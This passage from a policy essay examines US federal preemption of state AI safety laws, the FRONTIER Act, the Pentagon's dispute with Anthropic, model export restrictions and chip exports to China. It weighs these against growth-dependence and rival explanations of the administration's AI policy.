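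OpenAI had made a similar proposal that week, which it called "reverse federalism". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the company wanted Congress to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI would hardly have asked for these laws to apply nationwide if it feared the cost of complying with them, so it seems to have been more worried about what states would do next.

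Safety groups objected to preemption. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal proposal so far for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption.

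### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the safety part of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies.

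Preemption therefore covers a narrower range of subjects, but section 9 has no three-year limit. It also doesn't define "new". A court could read the word to cover only duties that states adopt after the bill passes, which would leave existing laws in force. The sponsors evidently intended to preempt existing laws too, because the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since section 9 doesn't list that subject.

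The bill could also leave some developers without an audit requirement. Its own requirement applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in spending would need an audit under the Illinois law but not under the federal bill. If section 9 displaced the Illinois requirement, that developer would not need one at all.

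For the largest labs, however, the bill is much stricter than the state laws it would replace. Each day of a violation counts separately toward fines of up to $1 million. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

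A suspension could cost far more than any state's disclosure rules. For the one-gigawatt site that loses $4.3 billion of equipment value a year, a 45-day order that left a fifth of the servers idle would waste

0.2 × $4.3 billion × 45/365 = $106 million

That is almost 190 times the highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with a draft of New York's law, before counting lost revenue. Officials might never use the power, and the bill would give developers hearings and court review. This procedure would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so developers would have less reason to fear improvised bans. Still, a legislator who wanted only to protect next year's investment would do better to leave the state laws in place. The sponsors would preempt those laws in exchange for a stronger federal system.

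That trade won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation saw progress but still objected to the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

### Anthropic's bill and the November proposals

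In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the order afterward. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

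Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. The revised act calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law but keep those that protect them more. The SAFE AI Act, another November proposal, would also keep stronger state laws.

For example, if the federal reporting deadline is 72 hours, the July bill would block a state from adopting a 24-hour deadline. A federal floor would allow the 24-hour deadline, but would replace California's 15-day deadline with the federal one.

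Other comparisons are harder, such as when a state requires yearly audits by any independent firm and federal law requires an audit by a licensed auditor every two years. The state law would be "more protective" only if frequency matters more than the auditor's quality, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide. Companies also wouldn't get most of what they want from preemption under a federal floor, because they would still have to follow every stricter state law.

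### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass by then, it will expire with the current Congress and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will run the House committees and decide which bills come to a vote. Trahan, who sits on the committee responsible for technology, will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority.

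This makes a repeat of the 2025 moratorium very unlikely. Republican leaders will no longer be able to attach preemption to a House defense bill on their own, and a proposal that removed state rules without adding federal duties would have little chance. But a Democratic majority doesn't rule out preemption. Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats, joined Trahan in releasing the draft, which includes three years of preemption.

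Passing a law with a floor will be difficult too. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump could veto one that kept strict state laws, since he has asked for a single, minimally burdensome standard. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If Congress and the president can't agree, the state laws remain, and the ones in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1. This gives companies and the White House a reason to accept federal duties they would otherwise resist.

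Whichever party runs the House after the elections, the executive branch's task force can keep suing states and the FTC can finish its statement. A court ruling in one of those disputes could change each side's bargaining position more than the election did.

### One national rule or many

The best argument for a national rule is that frontier AI affects the whole country. A lab trains one model and offers it in every state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for everyone, even though voters elsewhere don't elect its legislature. The dangers also cross state lines, and a federal agency with access to classified intelligence is better able than a small state office in Albany to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the research center CSIS, treats lower compliance costs as another benefit.

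Trump's argument about startups is stronger against California's training-data law than against the state safety laws. Trahan's office notes that the training-data law has no size threshold, so small companies and open-source developers must comply along with the largest labs.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has passed no comparable safety law. Carson told Roll Call that states had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. States can also test ideas on a smaller scale. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while the more modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, had become law. This record suggests that states are less reckless than warnings about fifty conflicting regimes imply, but it could equally mean that states yield to industry pressure.

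The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption if Congress first enacted strong federal duties and injured people could still sue developers under state law. A federal law that replaced only closely related state duties would give companies most of the uniformity they can reasonably say they need. The main difficulty is that a federal safety standard could become outdated within a few years, and if Congress then failed to update it, states under a permanent ban could not fill the gap. Limiting preemption to three years would address this problem better than the FRONTIER Act's permanent preemption.

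### How often growth was the leading argument

Growth led in only one of the main attempts.

| Attempt | Main argument for it | Role of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Avoiding a patchwork, competing with China | Secondary |
| Defense bill, November 2025 | Protecting the "Growth Engine" | Leading |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Winning the AI race, avoiding a patchwork | Secondary in the text, more prominent at the signing |
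| Challenge to Colorado's law, 2026 | Preventing false or biased outputs | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Competitiveness and dominance | Secondary |
| June draft and FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Uniform safety rules, innovation and leadership | Secondary |

The documents may understate how much officials cared about growth. A court can strike down a state law for burdening interstate commerce or restricting speech, but not for reducing GDP, so the lawyers who drafted the December order had little reason to dwell on growth. A social media post meant to persuade voters and members of Congress doesn't need legal grounds, so it can emphasize growth freely.

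Economic growth gave Trump a persuasive new reason for a policy his party already wanted. House Republicans proposed the moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, months before Trump presented state rules as a threat to growth. The White House kept asking for preemption in 2026, when it had largely returned to arguments about competitiveness and national security.

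## Whether frontier labs are treated as national champions

A national champion is a private company that a government favors and protects because it sees the company's success as a national interest. A White House that thought of frontier labs this way might spare them safety rules even if AI investment added nothing to growth. Officials rarely use the term, so the evidence has to come from what they do. There are five observable marks:

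- The government gives the company money or owns part of it.
- It protects the company from rivals, for example with tariffs.
- It exempts the company from rules that bind others.
- Its leaders and diplomats promote the company abroad.
- It expects something in return, such as domestic factories.

Airbus is the usual example of a national champion. France and West Germany set it up around 1970 because no European aircraft maker could compete with the Americans on its own. Governments paid much of the cost of developing new airliners through "launch aid", loans that Airbus repaid from sales. If a government lent $1 billion, to be repaid at $2 million per aircraft, and Airbus sold only 300, the government got back $600 million and lost the rest. Governments also owned shares, ministers promoted the planes on foreign trips, and the participating countries expected a share of the factory work.

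But European airlines could still buy from Boeing, and Airbus had to prove that its planes were safe before anyone could fly them. A company can therefore be a national champion without all five marks, and a government can favor a company while strictly regulating its safety.

Governments also have close relationships with companies that are not champions:

| Relationship | What the government provides | What it expects | If the company fails |
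|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractor | Payment for goods and services | Delivery as agreed | It looks for another supplier |
| Regulated utility | A protected local market | Service for everyone at approved prices | It keeps the service running under new owners |
| Firm too big to fail | Rescue in a crisis | Closer supervision | It steps in to protect the rest of the economy |
| National champion | Lasting help against foreign competitors | Jobs, factories or support for national aims | It often pays for a rescue or arranges a merger |

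### Stargate, federal land and exports

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate. The companies planned to spend $100 billion on American data centers at first, and up to $500 billion over four years. Unlike Airbus, which received public money, the venture was privately funded. But it was built around one lab, and Trump promoted it and promised to use emergency powers to help it get electricity.

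Most of the help that followed was open to any company. The permitting order of July 2025 covers every large data center project, including those by developers without their own AI models. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and invited companies to propose data centers and power plants there.

Trump also signed an order that month to promote American AI exports. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications, and the Commerce Department selects some for support from diplomats and federal lenders. Airbus received similar diplomatic promotion, but any American lab can join a group. Some labs have still gained more than others. OpenAI, for example, got a place in a giant data center campus in Abu Dhabi that Trump had helped announce on a visit in May 2025.

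### The stake in Intel

The chip maker Intel is the clearest recent case of an American national champion. In August 2025, the federal government agreed to buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion, for just under 10% of the company. It paid mostly with subsidies it had already awarded Intel but not yet handed over. The government took no seat on the board, but it can buy another 5% at a set price if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. That term discourages Intel from selling the factories, which the government wants it to keep. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his ties to China.

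The government's stake in Intel shows that this administration is willing to own part of a technology company, but not that it regards frontier labs as national champions. Intel does not train frontier models, and its chips are not the main ones in AI data centers. The government was trying to secure domestic chip manufacturing. It has also considered tariffs for that purpose, which would make data centers more expensive.

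### Proposed stakes in the labs, and a refused rescue

Trump has discussed similar stakes in frontier labs. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that on June 5, 2026, he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might invest directly. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Anthropic did not take part. The following month, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake.

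Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may be offering the government shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned 5% of a lab worth $1 trillion would hold $50 billion of shares. If a proposed cap on training cut the lab's value by 10%, the government would lose $5 billion on paper. That loss is too small to decide national policy, but it would give the officials who managed the fund a reason to oppose the cap.

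Ownership can also give a government control over a company. With a large enough stake, it could demand information or a vote on major decisions without passing a law. Tech Times reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of large corporations, wanted to go further than the OpenAI proposal. Gifts of 5% stakes would bring little control, so they fit Zuckerman's explanation better than Sanders's aims.

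The administration has refused to promise AI labs a rescue. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop", meaning a government guarantee for lenders, could help finance AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout, and that if one of the country's major labs failed, others would take its place.

A promise not to rescue anyone is easy to make during a boom, and a future administration could break it in a crisis. But if labs are interchangeable, as Sacks argued in refusing a rescue, the government can care about AI investment without protecting any particular lab.

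### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the government went much further than refusing help and tried to exclude Anthropic, one of the leading labs, from public business. The Defense Department had used its model Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for surveillance of Americans, and refused to lift those restrictions. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. It could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out.

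The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three measures that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took against Anthropic on February 27 and March 3. They designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military.

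Hegseth relied on two different laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. Anthropic (2026) set out the difference in its appeal brief:

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the designation on March 26 | Judges refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
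| Main ruling | Illegal retaliation, August 27 | Lawful, by 2–1, September 25 |
| Anthropic's position | Won | Asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

The Supply Chain Security Act is easier to apply to an American company than the procurement law, because it covers sabotage by "any person" rather than by "an adversary".

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. She called the government's record "slim". According to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, she believed officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

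The appeals court in Washington deferred to Hegseth. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify the supply-risk label. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

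The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier that objects to some uses of its tool might change or restrict it, because a commander needs to know that the tool will work in combat. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to stop a contractor from using Claude to write its payroll software. The black-box argument also applies to every frontier model, since nobody fully understands how any of them works. Anthropic similarly argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

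Anthropic's case was still open in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch.

### Why punish a company that matters to growth?

Part of the answer is that losing Anthropic's federal business would barely affect growth. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's wartime needs, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, awarded in 2025, was worth at most $200 million. In May 2026, with that designation still in force, the company raised $65 billion from investors, more than 300 times as much.

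The ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between the military and one of their largest AI customers. Anthropic might have lost access to the data centers it needs to operate. Other labs would probably have rented most of the capacity, because demand exceeded supply, but investors in all these companies would have had good reason to worry. Officials whose first concern was AI investment would at least have exempted Anthropic's suppliers.

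So the case counts against a strong version of growth dependence, in which officials avoid harming any important AI company. But it is compatible with a weaker version, in which they protect total investment and assume that one lab can replace another.

Officials may also have punished Anthropic because they did see it as a national champion. A government that regards a lab as a national asset may expect loyalty and react more harshly to a refusal than it would with an ordinary supplier. This could explain the anger Lin found in the record. But governments usually discipline a champion by changing its management or attaching conditions to their help, because they want to keep its products. Ordering every agency to stop using Claude permanently is closer to blacklisting a contractor.

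### The June shutdown

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality (law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

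The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, a user essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

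Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported a partial reversal two weeks later. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

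The restrictions lasted 18 days. If they left a fifth of the servers idle at a one-gigawatt site that loses $4.3 billion of equipment value a year, the waste would be

0.2 × $4.3 billion × 18/365 = $42 million

This figure, which excludes lost sales, is about 75 times the highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with New York's safety law. The White House was trying to protect developers from state disclosure rules while imposing a much more expensive restriction of its own without notice.

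### Voluntary commitments and secret requests

Governments usually want something from a champion in return for their support. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House plan that calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball concludes that the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) notes that calls for tighter guardrails were growing. The plan is less demanding than the Illinois audit law because a company that breaks a "morally binding" promise faces no fine.

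Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. The White House apparently had no general policy of excluding the company, although the Defense Department still called it a security risk.

The labs may have heavier obligations to the government in private than in public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three labs paused.

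VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government has more influence than the voluntary framework Trump ordered in June suggests. He does not identify the models or explain what would have happened if a lab had refused. Officials may have used legal threats, or the labs may have agreed because they shared the officials' concern.

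On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the administration and the labs were coordinating their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets. VandeHei reports that Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, called cooperation with the companies "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

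Clayton described the labs much as a European minister might describe Airbus. But the requested pause restricted research for security reasons, and the NSA published its warning about encryption sooner than the companies had expected. An administration that put share prices first would have had reason to delay the warning.

### Chip exports: growth against security

Chip exports offer a better test of priorities, because selling more chips brings revenue to an American company while giving foreign developers more computing power. Trump has mostly moved toward selling more:

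| Date | Decision | Effect on chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Would limit sales to most countries |
| April 2025 | Trump requires licenses to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Stops most H20 sales |
| May 2025 | Trump drops the Diffusion Rule | Removes the planned limits |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay 15% of revenue from certain chips sold to China | Reopens sales of weaker chips |
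| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share | Allows sales of better chips |

The Diffusion Rule would have let 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, set limits for most other countries and kept China cut off. The administration announced the rule's repeal two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers.

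The revenue shares are unusual because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration got around this with its January 2026 chip tariff, which it can collect when chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China.

**Growth is a weak explanation for these sales.** If Nvidia sold $50 billion of chips a year to China, the government would collect $12.5 billion at the 25% rate. Even if all $50 billion counted as American output, it would equal only 0.15% of GDP, and part of the money would go to factories in Taiwan. The sales would add to growth only in years when they increased. While chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one that an American data center cannot install. Dropping the Diffusion Rule similarly made it easier to build data centers abroad instead of at home.

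An official who cared mainly about domestic construction would therefore have little reason to loosen export controls. Loosening them makes more sense as a way to help chip makers by raising their profits and share prices, or as a strategy toward other countries.

**The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China** is that a ban would give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for their own chips, and so the money to improve them. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, they remain dependent on an American supplier. Nvidia can also spend its profits from China on research. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have made arguments of this kind.

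**The case against** selling the chips to China is that Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else, so the chips would help them catch up. China is also trying to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them, which weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

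The revenue shares are hard to defend on security grounds. A 25% payment does not make a chip safer if it would help the Chinese military, and there is little reason to restrict a chip that would not. The best defense is that many chips fall between these extremes and the payment compensates the public for a moderate risk, but nobody has shown that 25% is the right price.

### The defense bill

By December 2026, Congress was close to overruling the president on part of this policy. In July, lawmakers had moved to put three measures on chips and China into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed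 on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measures. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Nvidia's profits could override national security. Two months later, Nvidia's position weakened considerably. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned over a personal relationship that raised national security concerns, and that he returned after Trump vouched for him. Nash also reports that federal investigators were examining whether chips had been illegally rerouted to China, and that documents showed the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

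According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Trump may have to bargain. He could veto the defense bill, but vetoing it to protect chip sales to China would be hard to explain to voters.

Culpepper's work on business power would predict this outcome, since lobbying works less well once the public is paying attention. The ban also does not threaten American construction jobs, which helped its supporters. In 2025, Republican leaders had tried and failed to use the same annual bill to override state AI laws. In both years, AI companies had the president's support but still met resistance from members of his party.

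### Labs, the sector or construction?

The five marks are spread unevenly across the industry:

| | Public money or ownership | Protection from rivals | Exemption from rules | Promotion abroad | Obligations in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center developers | Federal land, offers of loans | Little | Lighter environmental review, tariff exemptions | Little | Few |
| Intel | Just under 10% state-owned | Possible chip tariffs | None | Little | Keeping control of its factories |
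| Nvidia | None | Little | Looser export controls | Strong | A share of revenue from China |
| OpenAI | Proposed stake | None | None of its own | Stargate, Abu Dhabi | Voluntary commitments |
| Anthropic | Proposed stake | None | None of its own | Open to it through the export program | Voluntary commitments, limits on two models |

Intel is the closest to a traditional national champion, followed by Nvidia, whose chief executive has had the president's personal support, but neither is a frontier lab. OpenAI received the most attention of any lab early in Trump's term, but it has no federal guarantee and no protection from American competitors. Anthropic's treatment shows that size does little to protect a lab in conflict with the government.

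The federal government most consistently favors building data centers in the United States. It offers land, faster permits and cheaper imported equipment, regardless of which lab will use the computing power. Trump's plan to tax American companies that build abroad reflects the same preference. The labs benefit as tenants of the data centers. They would benefit directly if Congress overrode state safety laws, but so would every other AI developer.

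This pattern roughly matches what growth dependence predicts, because construction and equipment orders are the part of AI that counts toward next year's GDP. The export decisions are the main exception. They helped chip makers sell scarce equipment abroad, and a government seeking growth in the United States has little reason to help them do that.

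## Growth dependence against other explanations

The Trump administration's help for data center construction fits growth dependence well. But a president worried about China would also want data centers, and so would one who took the industry's money or owned its shares. The main rivals to growth dependence are competition with China, opposition to regulation on principle, lobbying and campaign money, and officials' personal stakes in AI companies. An official can have all of these motives at once, but they lead to different predictions:

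- If officials depend on growth, they should resist the costliest rules most, even when AI executives ask for those rules.
- If they are worried about China, they should resist anything that slows American labs, whatever is happening to GDP, but accept rules that keep technology out of Chinese hands.
- If they oppose regulation on principle, their resistance should be older than the boom and should cover cheap rules as well as expensive ones.
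- If they are responding to lobbying and donations, policy should follow the donors' requests and change when the donors change their minds.
- If they are protecting their own wealth, they should favor the companies that they or their families own, starting when they acquire the stakes.

### Krugman's and Reich's accounts

Reich thinks private gain explains Trump's position. *Follow the money* (Reich, 2026) contrasts Trump's dismissal of safety warnings with the interests of Trump's sons, whose $3 billion venture firms profit from deregulated data centers. Truthdig's reprint of his argument, *Why Does Trump Love AI?* (2026), names one investment, American Data Centers. According to the Daily Dot, the financial firm Dominari Holdings launched that company and held 32% of it. Stockton and Slade report in *The Data Center Secret in Trump's Financial Disclosures* that Trump has also put millions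 of dollars of his own into companies such as Microsoft and Meta. The consumer group Public Citizen shares Reich's view, and its statement *Data Centers* calls the buildout "a big grift".

The dates don't fit this explanation well. Dominari launched American Data Centers in February 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's AI order. Within weeks the mining company Hut 8 took control of it and turned it into a bitcoin business. Later family investments may have strengthened Trump's support for AI, but they can't have started it. His own shares are a comparatively modest motive. If he held $10 million of them and a cap on AI training cut their value by 10%, he would lose $1 million. He has also proposed taxing American companies that build data centers abroad, which could hurt companies he holds shares in. His family's wealth doesn't explain why House Republicans proposed a moratorium on state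 AI laws.

Krugman agrees that nobody should dismiss personal greed as a motive, and presents his argument as an addition to Reich's. He argues that Trump needs an AI boom because little else in the economy is going well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials had begun to claim that AI would end inflation by cutting costs and eliminate the budget deficit by producing huge growth. This dependence differs from reliance on construction spending, because a cap on training would undermine those promises even if companies kept building data centers at the same pace.

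Krugman also thinks the boom has become a political liability, and cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which even a quarter of Republicans disapproved of Trump on AI. This is a problem for his account, because a president who supported AI only to win votes should have backed away from it. Instead, on August 31, 2026, nine weeks before the midterm elections, Trump warned opponents of data centers, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame," according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). He wrote that communities that refused data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Many Republicans were trying to avoid the subject at the time.

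Trump may have believed that prosperity would eventually win those voters over. He also can't run for president again, so he may care more about his economic record than about the next election. The commentator Matthew Yglesias suspects a simpler cause, that officials subtracted data center construction from GDP growth and were alarmed by how little was left. Yglesias thinks this reasoning is wrong for a dynamic market economy. Furman's estimate supports him, since it suggests that other sectors might have replaced about half of that construction's contribution to growth.

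### Which came first, the policy or the growth figures

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's AI order |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order and, a day later, hosts the Stargate announcement |
| May 2025 | House Republicans propose the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Renaissance Macro estimates that data centers have added more to growth than consumers |
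| By October 2025 | Furman's 92% estimate circulates widely |
| November 2025 | Trump calls AI investment a "Growth Engine" that states threaten |
| June 2026 | Trump orders voluntary reviews of frontier models |
| August 2026 | Trump calls data centers the "Golden Goose" |

The growth figures can't have prompted the policy. Before the election, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. They also proposed the moratorium before BEA published the figures behind Furman's estimate.

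Competition with China also predates growth dependence as a possible explanation for the reluctance to regulate AI. Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, finds that Trump barely mentioned AI during the campaign. His most serious discussion of it was a 2024 conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul, in which he called deepfakes dangerous but said that the United States had to take the lead over China.

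But Trump could see how much money was involved without GDP statistics. An administration official told Smith that Trump's interest in AI accelerated "when he saw the numbers", meaning the investments that companies were promising. A large car company might announce $5 billion or $10 billion, while the Stargate partners announced up to $500 billion on his first full day in office.

Announcing a $500 billion investment is valuable to a president even if the investment adds little to growth. Spread evenly over four years, it would be $125 billion a year, or about 0.4% of GDP. If three-quarters of that went to imports, about 0.1% of GDP would remain. A president who wanted impressive announcements would support AI investment whether or not the economy depended on it, and this motive existed from the start of Trump's term.

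Growth dependence in the stricter sense seems to have developed during 2025. By December, according to Smith, many people in the administration believed that AI was producing virtually all the growth in an otherwise stagnant economy. Estimates of AI's net contribution were much lower, but the belief matters more for explaining decisions. Governors Kevin Stitt, an Oklahoma Republican, and Josh Shapiro, a Pennsylvania Democrat, also jointly promoted data centers as an economic opportunity for their states. That fits the theory that holding office, more than ideology, makes politicians care about investment.

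The review order of June 2, 2026 is harder for growth dependence to explain. The latest figures at the time were for the first quarter, when technology investment supplied about three-quarters of growth before subtracting imports and AI investment supplied about a third after subtracting them. If reluctance to regulate rose and fell with those figures, the government was unlikely to start reviewing models in June. The order placed little burden on companies because the reviews were voluntary, so it is only weak evidence against the theory. Ten days later, however, the government imposed mandatory restrictions on two Anthropic models because of concerns about hacking, a specific security threat that outweighed whatever concern officials had about growth.

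### Comparisons with other governments

If dependence on AI investment prevents regulation, the most dependent governments should regulate least. Four other governments don't follow this pattern.

| Place | Exposure to AI investment | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | High, through income tax on technology shares and pay | Veto of SB 1047, September 29, 2024 | The bill targeted models by size and cost instead of by how people use them |
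| California | Higher still | Signing of SB 53, September 29, 2025 | Protecting the public while the industry keeps growing |
| South Korea | High, through chip exports | Passage of the AI Basic Act, December 26, 2024; in force January 22, 2026 | Developing the industry and building public trust |
| European Union | Low | Proposal to delay parts of the AI Act, November 19, 2025 | Late technical standards and high compliance costs |
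| China | Substantial, but well below the American level | Promise of faster legislation, November 3, 2026 | Safety throughout the life of AI systems |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut a model down and to hire auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He had also worried publicly about a chilling effect on AI developers.

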